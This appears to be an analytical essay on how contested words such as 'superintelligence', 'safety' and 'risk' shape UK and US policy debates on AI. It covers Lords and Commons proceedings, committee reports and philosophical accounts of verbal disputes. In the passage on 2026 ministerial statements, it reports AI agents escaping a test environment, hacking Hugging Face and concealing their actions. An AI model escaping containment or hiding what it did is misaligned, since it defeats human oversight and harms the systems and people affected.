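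Four of the ten offered no definition. Most of the others agreed that superintelligence means being cleverer than people, but they did not agree on how much cleverer, or at what. The difference matters for programs like AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. Tarassenko, an engineer, told the House that AlphaFold is already superhuman, but only in its narrow field. He took his scale from a Google DeepMind paper that distinguishes narrow AI, built for one application, from general AI. Patel cited the same work on proteins as a benefit that regulation should not hold back. A moratorium on all superhuman AI would cover a successor to AlphaFold, but one on AI that surpasses people across all domains would not. Strasburger's phrase could be read either way.

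The bishop worried about a machine that chooses its own ends. He thought people would have little to fear from a brilliant machine that served the common good. Strasburger shared the bishop's worry but began with a different one, that a small group of people might use an obedient superintelligence to make everyone else powerless. Markham's kill switch would help against a disobedient machine but not against the people who control the switch.

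These differences did not cause most of the disagreement about the moratorium, however. Five peers wanted a moratorium or a prohibition, and most of the others doubted that one could work. Three of the doubters raised objections that even a perfect definition of superintelligence would not have answered. Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not take part while Donald Trump was president. Tarassenko called it unenforceable. Markham argued that superintelligence would be much easier to build in secret than nuclear weapons, which North Korea had acquired anyway.

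The word "moratorium" may have caused more trouble than "superintelligence". Hunt asked about an international moratorium, and nobody proposed that Britain should stop alone. Yet Markham, the last to speak before the minister, mainly objected to a "one-sided moratorium" that would constrain the West. He may have meant that any moratorium becomes one-sided once a rogue state ignores it, which is a serious objection. If so, he and Hunt disagreed about inspection and enforcement, which they could usefully have discussed if the order of speakers had allowed it.

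### "The subject of ongoing debate"

The government had already given its position on 26 January, when Hunt asked what plans it had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd, a junior minister in the science and business departments, replied that superintelligence was "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable", according to Hansard. She added that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, would look out for emerging risks, including "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence".

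Lloyd gave no plan and mentioned the unsettled definition first, though she did not claim that the government had to wait for a definition. Baroness Harding suggested a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, modelled on the one that the philosopher Mary Warnock led on human embryology in the 1980s. Such a commission could have proposed a definition. Lloyd answered by praising the AI Security Institute's existing work. When Lord St John then asked which economic risks came with superintelligent AI as distinct from generative AI, she again referred to the debate about how AI would develop and how fast.

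Other ministers used nearly the same wording. In a written answer of December 2025, Kanishka Narayan wrote of "considerable debate and uncertainty" around superintelligence, though he added that the government must take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 3 February 2026, Lord Leong told the Lords that there was "considerable debate" about superintelligence and that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard). In July a minister assured peers that "we will legislate where we need to" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). Without a settled definition of need, nobody could tell whether the government was late to legislate.

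Experts disagreed about whether superintelligence was possible, and a government may reasonably hesitate to regulate something that might never exist. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for members of parliament, still called superintelligence hypothetical in October. The lack of a definition was a weaker reason to hesitate. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and ministers could have named those companies without defining superintelligence. When Clement-Jones reminded Lloyd of the promise, she answered that existing regulators were already acting and that the government did not speculate about future legislation. Apparently the missing definition was not the reason the government held back, or at least not the main reason.

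Hunt returned to the Warnock example on 29 January. Warnock's committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when laboratories could keep them alive for only two. The committee chose a limit that any laboratory could measure, without first settling when a human being becomes a person. The example shows that a legislature can draw a line without resolving the hardest question in a field. It does not show that a limit on superintelligence would be easy to write, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a day.

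By the end of the debate on 29 January, Lloyd had a definition she could use. She credited Tarassenko with bringing "precision to the definitions" but, in the same sentence, turned to how uncertain the next five, 10 or 20 years of AI were. She did not adopt his scale or explain why. She did not use the words "superintelligence" or "moratorium" in her reply, although Hunt had asked only about these. She spoke of keeping AI "secure and controllable" and of regulating most systems at the point of use, with each sector's regulator responsible for AI in its own field.

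Clement-Jones had just attacked that approach, arguing that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. Lloyd restated the policy without answering the objection. She closed by arguing that Britain would be safest if it became a global leader in building and using AI. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reported this as the government's way of dismissing the moratorium. The strategy is coherent if Markham is right that the winner takes all. But it is also an argument for joining the race that Hunt wanted to stop, and Lloyd never told him so.

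### Good manners and four minutes

Nobody shouted at an opponent. Peers address the House as a whole instead of one another, refer to an opponent as "the noble Lord" and speak in turn. Most speakers, including those who thought a moratorium would fail, began by congratulating Hunt. Hunt said he was "no Luddite", although nobody had called him one. The only shouting in the transcript of the questions on 26 January came when peers called out "Labour!" to settle whose turn it was.

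Members of Reddit's hostile AI communities also use everyday language, so the Lords' rules seem to matter at least as much as vocabulary in preventing the "shouting matches" that Schmidt and Zhang complain of. The comparison is loose, since peers know one another, speak under their own names and have reputations to protect. A forum that adopted the Lords' forms of address would probably not become as civil.

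The rules on time are less helpful, because they make it sensible for a peer who wants action to leave "superintelligence" undefined. Hunt opened with eight minutes, and the nine peers after him had an advisory limit of four minutes each. When Neville-Jones ran over, a government whip, who helps to manage business in the House, interrupted to remind everyone of the limit. Tarassenko joked that saying anything intelligent about superintelligence in that time would need "a superhuman effort". He spent roughly a quarter of his speech on definitions, more than anyone else, which left him less time to argue for his commission and his consultation.

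Hunt had used a procedure called a Question for Short Debate, which ends with the minister's reply. The peer who asked the question has no right to respond, so Hunt could not point out that Lloyd had left out the moratorium. The House doesn't vote either. Peers who vote on a bill have to agree on its wording, or at least choose between two versions, but ten peers making speeches can each mean something different by "superintelligence". Lord Holmes used the same procedure on 4 June to ask whether Britain needed a general AI bill.

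Short speeches do let the House hear from a wider range of people. Within an hour the Lords heard from an engineer, a bishop and several former ministers, and Markham praised the mixture of technical, regulatory, philosophical and religious knowledge. Schmidt and Zhang hope for something similar when they call for everyone affected by a rule to take part in making it. If Tarassenko had spoken alone for 40 minutes, the House would have got a better definition but heard a narrower range of opinion. The format lacks a second round in which the speakers could find out where they had misunderstood one another.

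### From a word to a description

From the summer of 2026, ministers had actual events to describe. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement of 7 September, Narayan (2026) told the Commons that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely unsupervised, had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". In each case people had given the agent a task, usually with some rules, and left it alone for hours or days. Rough's briefing describes one incident in which agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment, reached the internet, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done.

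Narayan's description shows how well everyday language can work. Its only technical term is "agent", and a reader can see that it fits what happened at Hugging Face without deciding whether the model was superintelligent. Some cases are borderline. An agent that finds a faster, legal way to book a flight has also done something its operator did not anticipate, so the description relies on the word "consequential" to distinguish that case from a break-in. But people can use evidence to argue about such cases one at a time, which they can't do for a machine that does not exist yet.

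Backbenchers kept using the older word. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which contains its own statutory definition. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that the campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and that bills of this kind very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of the two Houses had asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

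Also in September, Lord Goldsmith asked in writing about talks with other governments on the dangers of "superintelligent artificial intelligence". The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), acknowledged "serious risks" and described international research on testing, but again did not use his term. Five days earlier, Narayan had assured a committee chair by letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which leaves open the option of doing nothing.

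Ben Lake, a member of parliament for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, changed his term for the technology he wanted to restrict. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported that he planned to use a debate on 26 October to demand restrictions on "superintelligent AI" and an international agreement to control it. By 19 November he was calling the technology "runaway machine intelligence" and leading what *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described as the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. Members had discussed AI safety in December 2025, but in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating room.

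"Runaway" probably works better in conversations with voters. People know what a runaway train is, and the word places the danger in the loss of control rather than in the machine's intelligence. But it could mean a system that ignores instructions or one that improves itself faster and faster, and those call for different precautions. The word also implies disapproval. Hardly anyone would defend runaway intelligence, just as hardly anyone would defend reckless driving, so a developer can fully support the restriction and insist that its own model is under control. Lake would then have to define "runaway", and would face much the same problem Hunt did in January. Lake also still used "superintelligent" when he spoke before the debate, citing an engineer who had left Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could pose an existential threat within the decade.

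### A committee asks for definitions

On 18 November, the day before Lake's debate, the Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, beginning with "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The other nine include no legal power to inspect models, no compulsory incident reporting, no power to halt a model's deployment and weak protection for whistleblowers.

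When asked about plans in January, Lloyd had mentioned that the definition was unsettled. The committee instead treats missing definitions as work the government has not done. The peers tried to define a kind of machine, while the committee wants to define the harm a machine might do and how much of it people should tolerate. It holds that the government must make such decisions, accountable to Parliament and informed by research. This seems right, because "acceptable" is not a scientific term. Engineers can estimate how often an agent will break out of its test environment, but they have no special authority on what rate is acceptable.

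Several of the other gaps depend on that one. A regulator with the power to halt a model needs to know what level of danger justifies using it, and a company that must report incidents needs to know what counts as one. Other gaps could be closed now, because protecting engineers from dismissal and giving inspectors access to models don't require an agreed threshold. The committee also suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. That would put a vague word into law and leave courts to decide what it covers, much as Hart's judge must decide what counts as a vehicle. British factories have operated for half a century under a similarly vague duty, which requires employers to protect their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable".

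The committee had more time than the peers, and it could ask questions. Its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), describes a session in October at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Members immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, who could object on the spot if they thought a critic had misused a word. The AI Security Institute and senior officials appeared last.

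Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September, a day before Stan's report on the superintelligence letter. The committee's report covers sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause, and calls the law on AI "patchy and confused". So Parliament worked on present harms and on superintelligence in the same week. One week cannot show how much attention each would have received without the other, but it gives no support to the idea that talk of extinction stops a legislature from working on anything else.

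Questioning does not always produce clarity either. In May 2023, Sam Altman testified at a US Senate hearing chaired by Senator Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have had the effect on jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that Altman had still not told the senators his worst fear, and Blumenthal asked again. Altman replied that the industry might cause significant harm to the world. The questioning corrected the mistake about jobs, which a series of four-minute speeches would probably have let stand, but Altman's new answer still did not specify the harm.

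The European Parliament had less freedom to leave words undefined, because it was making law. The AI Act, which it adopted together with the governments of the member states, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Act places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model is one of them if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of computation. A regulator can check that number without taking a position on superintelligence, but it is only a proxy, and a dangerous model could fall below it.

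### The Prime Minister's four principles

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister. He announced that humans must always remain in control of AI and offered four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives a written version. In substance, they are:

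- AI does what "we" want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI is a force for good, built for purposes such as science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

The written version refers to "recursive self-improvement" and does not mention superintelligence, but Burnham and the AI Security Institute describe this process slightly differently. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the session, in which Burnham read from a letter the institute had sent him. The letter described recursive self-improvement as AI building more capable AI "without any human involvement". In the press release, Burnham describes systems that build themselves "without human control".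 Suppose that engineers at a laboratory approve every change an AI makes to its successor but no longer understand the changes. Humans are still involved, so the laboratory has not reached recursive self-improvement by the institute's wording, though it arguably has by Burnham's. If an agreement ever forbids the process, its scope will depend heavily on which wording its drafters copy.

The principles on openness and outside checks are fairly easy to test, because we can check whether a developer reported an incident within a week and whether experts got into the building. (Burnham told the committee that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", a detail missing from the written version.) The principle on control is harder to test because it does not specify who "we" are. Software that flags workers for discipline without good cause may do exactly what their employer wants. It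 is also unclear who counts as "bad actors", since governments rarely apply the term to themselves.

Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", because "then we are all talking the same language". The principles supply a common set of everyday words, and the government had committed itself to more than it had in January, without waiting for a definition of superintelligence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that produced *Guardrails for growth*, welcomed the principles as an echo of that report. He then asked whether the companies would follow them, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that he had spoken directly to leading laboratories, and that some people there thought intervention was needed.

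Incident reporting and independent verification appear in both the committee's list of gaps and the four principles, but none of the principles addresses the committee's first gap, the missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. Two governments could both honour a commitment to human control even if one required a tested off-switch and the other required only a record of what the system did. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these could include the missing thresholds.

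## Which everyday words block the discussion, and how?

If the government defined acceptable harm, as the Commons committee asked, it would remove one obstacle to discussing AI risk, but others would remain. Two speakers may use a word in different senses without noticing. A word may come to cover so many things that it tells the listener very little. Or it may assume the point the speakers disagree about.

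### One word, several senses

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers discuss how to keep advanced AI from pursuing goals that conflict with human interests. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes the site's statement that such systems "may pose the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen". "Greatest" could refer to how likely the disaster is, how bad it would be, or the two combined. Safety engineers usually use "risk" to mean the combination, and the EU's AI Act defines it the same way.

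Suppose one technology has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, and another is almost certain to kill 500. Multiplying likelihood by deaths gives 1,000 for the first and about 500 for the second, so an engineer might call the first the greater risk. Someone who uses "risk" to mean likelihood would say the second is. The two could argue about which risk is greater even though they agree on all the numbers.

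Members of the public often use "risk" in yet another sense. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that experts' judgements of risk tended to follow estimated deaths, while lay people's depended more on dread, a factor that includes whether anyone can control the danger and whether it threatens future generations. An official who says the risk from chatbots is small because few people have died may not be answering a parent who is frightened that nobody seems to be in charge of the chatbots.

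Writers also use "existential" and "catastrophic" interchangeably. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, write of "long-term, catastrophic, existential risks". Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss both under the heading "Catastrophic/Existential Harms", and their examples of catastrophe include large-scale terrorism. But if terrorists used AI to design a virus and killed ten million people, the attack would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover.

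The difference affects what people have to prove. Someone who wants laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA needs to show only that an attack using it is plausible. If they call such an attack an existential risk, a sceptic can answer that no virus would kill everybody. That may well be true, but it doesn't weaken the case for screening. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have some justification for merging the two words, since they argue that researchers should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic harms and lesser ones, but a finance minister dividing money between vaccines and research on controlling AI needs that line.

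"Safety" can describe a product or name a field of research. Engineers commonly call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment, and they judge this for a particular use. A chatbot that is safe for practising French may be unsafe for deciding who sees a doctor first. The field of AI safety has conferences and grants, and ministers invite its experts to meetings. People who say that bias "is a safety issue" may mean that a biased product should fail inspection, or that researchers who study bias should get some of the grants and invitations. A listener could agree with one claim and not the other.

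### How "safety" came to cover so much

Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, argue that "safety" has undergone concept creep, a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual widening of words to do with harm. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. The word later spread to adults at work and to messages online, which Haslam calls horizontal creep because these cases are of a different kind. He uses "vertical creep" for the word's spread to milder cases, where the act was unintentional, happened only once or targeted an equal.

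Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' definition of safety, partly because international standards for electronics and cars already rely on it. They find horizontal creep towards both social injustice and human extinction. In 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, warned in *Science* about threats to human rights, social justice and democracy. They added: "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too." As evidence of vertical creep, Fearnley and Habli cite researchers who want safety tests to cover users' emotional wellbeing. Engineers had traditionally counted only severe psychological injury, such as trauma.

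They attribute the widening mainly to the technology. A lift or a signal box cannot flatter a lonely teenager for six hours a night, so engineers had no reason to consider that kind of harm.

The examples show that people now use "safety" very broadly, but not that its meaning has widened steadily, as that of "bullying" has. Fearnley and Habli compare how engineers use the word with how another community talks about AI, and they quote recent writers instead of tracking usage year by year. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that people have defined AI safety by catastrophe for as long as the phrase has existed. If so, AI safety included extinction from the start, and people added bias and emotional wellbeing later.

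Some of the evidence for vertical creep is also weaker than it looks. Fearnley and Habli quote the EU's AI Act as banning manipulation likely to cause "physical or psychological harm", but that wording comes from the 2021 draft. The adopted text requires "significant harm", so lawmakers added a severity threshold.

The breadth of the word "safety" has drawbacks. After Britain's AI summit in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas, whom Fearnley and Habli quote, complained that the summit's declaration stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the American agency that protects workers from injury also had to prevent discrimination. Fearnley and Habli also see an advantage in the broad meaning, because a company that can't assume everyone takes "safe" to mean "free of physical danger" has to list the harms it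 has considered. Engineers already do something like this in a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The practice began in Britain's nuclear industry more than sixty years ago.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This broad definition puts research on biased hiring software in the same field as research on rogue superintelligence. They reject a narrower definition that concentrates on catastrophes from future systems, because it marginalizes research on bias and privacy. They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophers who study why an AI might seek power. Even their broad definition leaves out some questions about AI, such as who may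 legitimately exercise power through it and how it might improve political representation.

They judge each account by whether it explains what the existing research has in common and whether adopting it would help reduce harm. Researchers on neglected harms would get more funding and more of a say in policy if everyone agreed that they worked on AI safety. This is a good argument for using the word broadly in the name of a field, but not when describing a product. "Public health" can cover sewers, vaccines and smoking without causing trouble because no inspector has to certify a town as publicly healthy. An inspector who has to certify a model as safe needs a list of harms and a limit for each, and that list gets longer as the meaning of "safe" gets broader.

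### Words that assume the answer

In 2020 Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote that if we build machines more capable than people and "they don't want to obey us," humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. This warning doesn't depend on whether machines have desires. Hugging Face had to deal with the same break-in whether or not the agents that hacked it "wanted" anything. But the word "want" allows a sceptic to answer that machines don't want anything and consider the matter closed.

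LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, examine many words of this kind, including "hallucinate". A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there. A language model has no perceptions, and when researchers say that it hallucinates, they mean that it has produced something false, such as a reference to a book that does not exist. Yet the headline "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans" invites readers to picture the model as a mind slightly less confused than a human one. The word also suggests a temporary fault in something that normally perceives accurately, although a model produces true and false sentences by the same process. Image-processing researchers once used "hallucination" approvingly, for invented detail that was false but sometimes useful.

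"Reasoning" has a similar history. Jason Wei and colleagues found that models solved more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps first. They left open whether the model was actually "reasoning", but titled their paper "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Some models now have a "thinking" setting. Turning it on produces more text before the answer, and often a better answer, but the label implies that the model is actually thinking, which is still an open question.

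"Frontier AI" means the most capable AI models, and the British government used the term in the title of its discussion paper *Frontier AI: Capabilities and Risks*. Gina Helfrich argued in *The Harms of Terminology* (2024) that people should reject it. One reason to agree is that a frontier is usually something people push forward, and anyone who stops there falls behind. Someone who proposes a halt therefore has to counter that implication as well as the objections to a halt. "The most capable models" is longer but refers to the same systems without implying that development should continue.

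The sober alternatives can also assume an answer. LaCroix and colleagues prefer to say that a model produces a statistically likely sequence of words. That is accurate, but they use it to deny that the model thinks, while acknowledging that scholars disagree about whether language models capture meaning. We could accurately describe a surgeon's speech as the result of nerve signals without learning whether the surgeon understands anatomy.

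### Who gains from loose words?

LaCroix and colleagues argue that much of this ambiguity is strategic, in that it serves the people who use it. They coin the term "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning while keeping the technical meaning to fall back on. "Agent" is one of their examples. Google describes its agents as systems that "show reasoning, planning, and memory and have a level of autonomy". A customer who reads this may picture a capable assistant and buy the product. If the agent then books the wrong flight, the company could reply that an agent is only a program that calls a language model in a loop until some condition is met.

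LaCroix and colleagues count this as strategic even if speakers don't intend to deceive anyone. It is enough that people will foreseeably misunderstand the wording and that institutions reward it. Researchers get attention and grants from it, companies get investors, and journalists get stories. The paper cites marketing research that found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, and suggested that companies might benefit from aiming their products at them.

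This establishes a motive, but the evidence that speakers actually fall back on the technical meaning is weaker. Most of the examples pair an evocative phrase with a narrow definition rather than show a speaker making a bold claim, being challenged and retreating. Wei and colleagues, for instance, printed their caveat in the same paper as their title. If a foreseeable misunderstanding is enough to make wording strategic, much popular science is strategic too, and the charge is milder than a word derived from "gaslight" suggests.

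Loose words can also be useful, as LaCroix and colleagues partly concede. They write that sciences normally start with inexact everyday terms and sharpen them later. Psychologists' work on reward and learning in the early twentieth century influenced the design of learning algorithms, which then helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine cells do. Nobody could have defined "reward" at the outset in a way that suited laboratory animals, computer programs and brain cells. If researchers had waited for such a definition, they might never have noticed the connection.

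Imprecise words also let people outside the field take part. A patient can tell a doctor that a chatbot "made up" a dose. "Made up" describes a mental act too, and without such verbs the patient would have to learn a phrase like "stochastic error" before complaining.

LaCroix and colleagues answer that until the 1990s such language circulated mostly among experts who knew its limits, but that it now reaches a public that does not know them. That is a good reason to explain a word when using it in public, but a weaker reason to avoid it, as they recommend, because the public needs short words even more than experts do. They also argue that terms like "agent" help sustain fears of superintelligence. That may be true, but a warning that uses a loaded word can still be correct.

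### Dropping the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a way to find out how much of a dispute depends on a word. The parties stop using the word and see whether they still disagree about any part of the original dispute. If they do, the disagreement is real, and they can now state it more clearly. If they don't, the dispute was probably verbal, meaning it existed only because they used the word in different senses.

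Chalmers borrows an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel clings to the trunk and keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? Without the phrase "go round", one can say that he passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, and that the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. Everyone accepts both statements, so there is nothing left to argue about.

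Suppose a minister tells a public meeting that a new chatbot for schools is safe, and a teacher replies that it isn't. The chair asks them to continue without "safe", "dangerous" or any obvious synonym. The minister says testers tried and failed to make the chatbot explain how to build a weapon. The teacher says some pupils talk to it for hours every night and have stopped seeing their friends. Both statements can be true, and if the minister and the teacher believe each other, the meeting can move on to what to do about the pupils.

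The minister may not believe the teacher, though. Perhaps the minister thinks this happens to one pupil in a thousand and the teacher thinks one in twenty, which a survey could settle. Or they may both accept a figure of one in a hundred but disagree about whether a school should tolerate it in return for better results in mathematics. A survey won't resolve that disagreement, but the meeting would at least know what it was voting on. While the two were using the word "safe", nobody in the audience could have told which of these disagreements they were hearing.

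The method also works on verbs for mental activity. In the 1970s the AI researcher Drew McDermott, whom LaCroix and colleagues quote, complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND. He told them to use a meaningless label like G0034 instead, and then see whether they could convince themselves or anyone else that the code implemented some part of understanding. This test is fairer than insisting on the phrase "statistically likely sequence", because a program could pass it.

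### When people argue over what a word should mean

Chalmers's method has limits, because the words people use as replacements may be just as contested. The minister and the teacher managed without "safe", but if the chair had also banned "harm" and then "ought", they would soon have had nothing left to say. Chalmers accepts that some concepts may be too basic to replace in this way.

People also have reasons to fight over the word itself. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell discuss a dispute about whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was a great athlete. The speakers may agree about every race the horse ran, so if they stop using the word "athlete", they have nothing left to dispute about the horse. Plunkett and Sundell argue that the speakers can still genuinely disagree about whether people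 should give a horse the kind of honour that goes with the word. They call this metalinguistic negotiation, which means using a word to argue for a view about how people should use it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini do this openly. They describe how researchers use "AI safety" and then argue for using it differently, because the choice affects who gets grants and who advises governments. When a government founds an AI safety institute (Britain has since renamed its own), what the word covers affects whom the institute hires. Tasioulas might agree with Harding and Kirk-Giannini about every harm that AI does and still object to calling them all safety problems. If they dropped the word, they might see that they disagree about budgets and responsibilities. That would be progress, although the institute would still need a name.

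In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the British philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some disputes over what a word means never end, and gave democracy and art as examples. Calling a country democratic praises it for several things at once, and people rank those things differently. One person may call a country democratic because its elections are fair, while another refuses because the poor have little influence between elections. Both can give good reasons, and neither can prove the other wrong.

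"Safe", like "democratic", is a term of praise for something with several parts. But Gallie had a further condition, that the rivals all claim to carry forward an exemplar, a past achievement they all acknowledge. AI safety has no obvious exemplar. Some people point to aviation, which became very safe over several decades. Others reply that aviation engineers learned from crashes, whereas people might not survive a loss of control over superintelligence to learn from it. Without a shared exemplar, the argument over "safety" may be easier to end than the one over democracy, at least when people need the word for a single purpose, such as granting a licence.

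### How much of the dispute is about words?

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to measure how often disputes about AI rest on meanings rather than on facts or values. They used the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many leading AI researchers and executives and typically talk for two to three hours. The first version, from December 2025, covered 463 episodes. A revised version from September 2026 covers 491, with noticeably different results.

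Language models did most of the analysis. Two models separately summarised what each guest said about AI, then broke it down into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared the two results and chose one or combined them. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a value judgement or a definition. They also added unstated premises that a guest's argument needed. Finally, they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for the point where the two lines of reasoning split.

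For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued on the podcast that sudden extinction is implausible. According to the models' reconstruction, he thinks that progress will be gradual, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that people will improve the safeguards as they go, as they did with jet engines. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can adequately control a superintelligent system. Even if the two adopted the same definition of superintelligence, they could still disagree about whether people can control it.

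The table gives the results of the revised version, as percentages of the root disagreements on each topic.

| Root of the disagreement | Existential risk | Employment | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.2 | 37.8 | 42.3 |
| Forecasts | 25.7 | 47.8 | 10.7 |
| Current facts | 19.0 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Values | 11.1 | 6.7 | 29.6 |
| Meanings | 4.0 | 0.2 | 10.4 |

On existential risk, definitions were the root of only one disagreement in 25. They made up 5.5% of the premises on that topic, so they caused no more than their share of the disagreements. Current facts made up 38.6% of the premises but were the root of only 19.0% of the disagreements. The guests disagreed more often about how AI works and where it will lead. On employment, a recurring question was whether AI, like earlier technologies, will create many jobs as well as destroy many.

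These numbers should be treated with some caution because they changed a lot between versions. In the first version, 17.3% of the disagreements about existential risk were rooted in meanings and 1.2% in values. In the revised version, the share for meanings is less than a quarter as large, and the share for values is about nine times as large. Truong and colleagues had added episodes and switched to newer models, so it is hard to tell what caused the change. The revised version is probably more reliable. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains of reasoning that the models had extracted from 30 summaries, and both fully accepted 196 of them. In the earlier check, at least one of the students was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. The first version's conclusion that moral values hardly matter in these disputes therefore no longer looks safe, though the figures might change again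 with newer models.

The categories also depend on judgement. The investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky differed over whether anyone could test the argument for catastrophe. The researchers counted this as a disagreement about values, although it is hardly a moral one. Another pair differed partly over whether the idea of a superintelligence taking over is coherent, and the researchers counted that as a disagreement about meanings.

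The study may miss some verbal disputes. The models compared guests who mostly appeared in separate episodes, so they could detect different definitions but not misunderstandings as they happened. If one guest uses "existential risk" to mean extinction and another uses it to mean any great catastrophe, the models may group both under the same topic and classify the difference as a disagreement about causes.

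Fridman's guests also have hours to explain themselves and a host who asks what they mean. Peers with four minutes each and strangers on Reddit have neither, so meanings probably cause more trouble there. But the share for existential risk would have to be more than ten times as high for meanings to outweigh everything else. Clearer words would help LeCun and Yampolskiy state exactly what they disagree about, but they would still have to find out which of them is right.

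## Can "superintelligence" be defined well enough to write a rule?

Two podcast guests who mean different things by "superintelligence" can stop using the word, but lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence must replace the word with a test engineers can use to determine which models are illegal. The test could compare AI with people, or set a threshold for harm, computation or spending. OpenAI's leaders have proposed another option, which is to measure how well a model predicts text.

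### Comparing AI with people

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. An AI system counts if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also counts if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government. People who try to get around the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", or forced shutdown and dissolution, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

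*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described the aim as stopping companies from "building machines humans cannot control". Whether a machine can be controlled is a separate question from whether it matches human ability. A model could do most office work as well as a person and still switch off when told to. Computer worms far less capable than any chatbot have spread for years after people tried to stop them. The part of the definition about disempowerment is therefore closer to the stated aim than the part about matching people.

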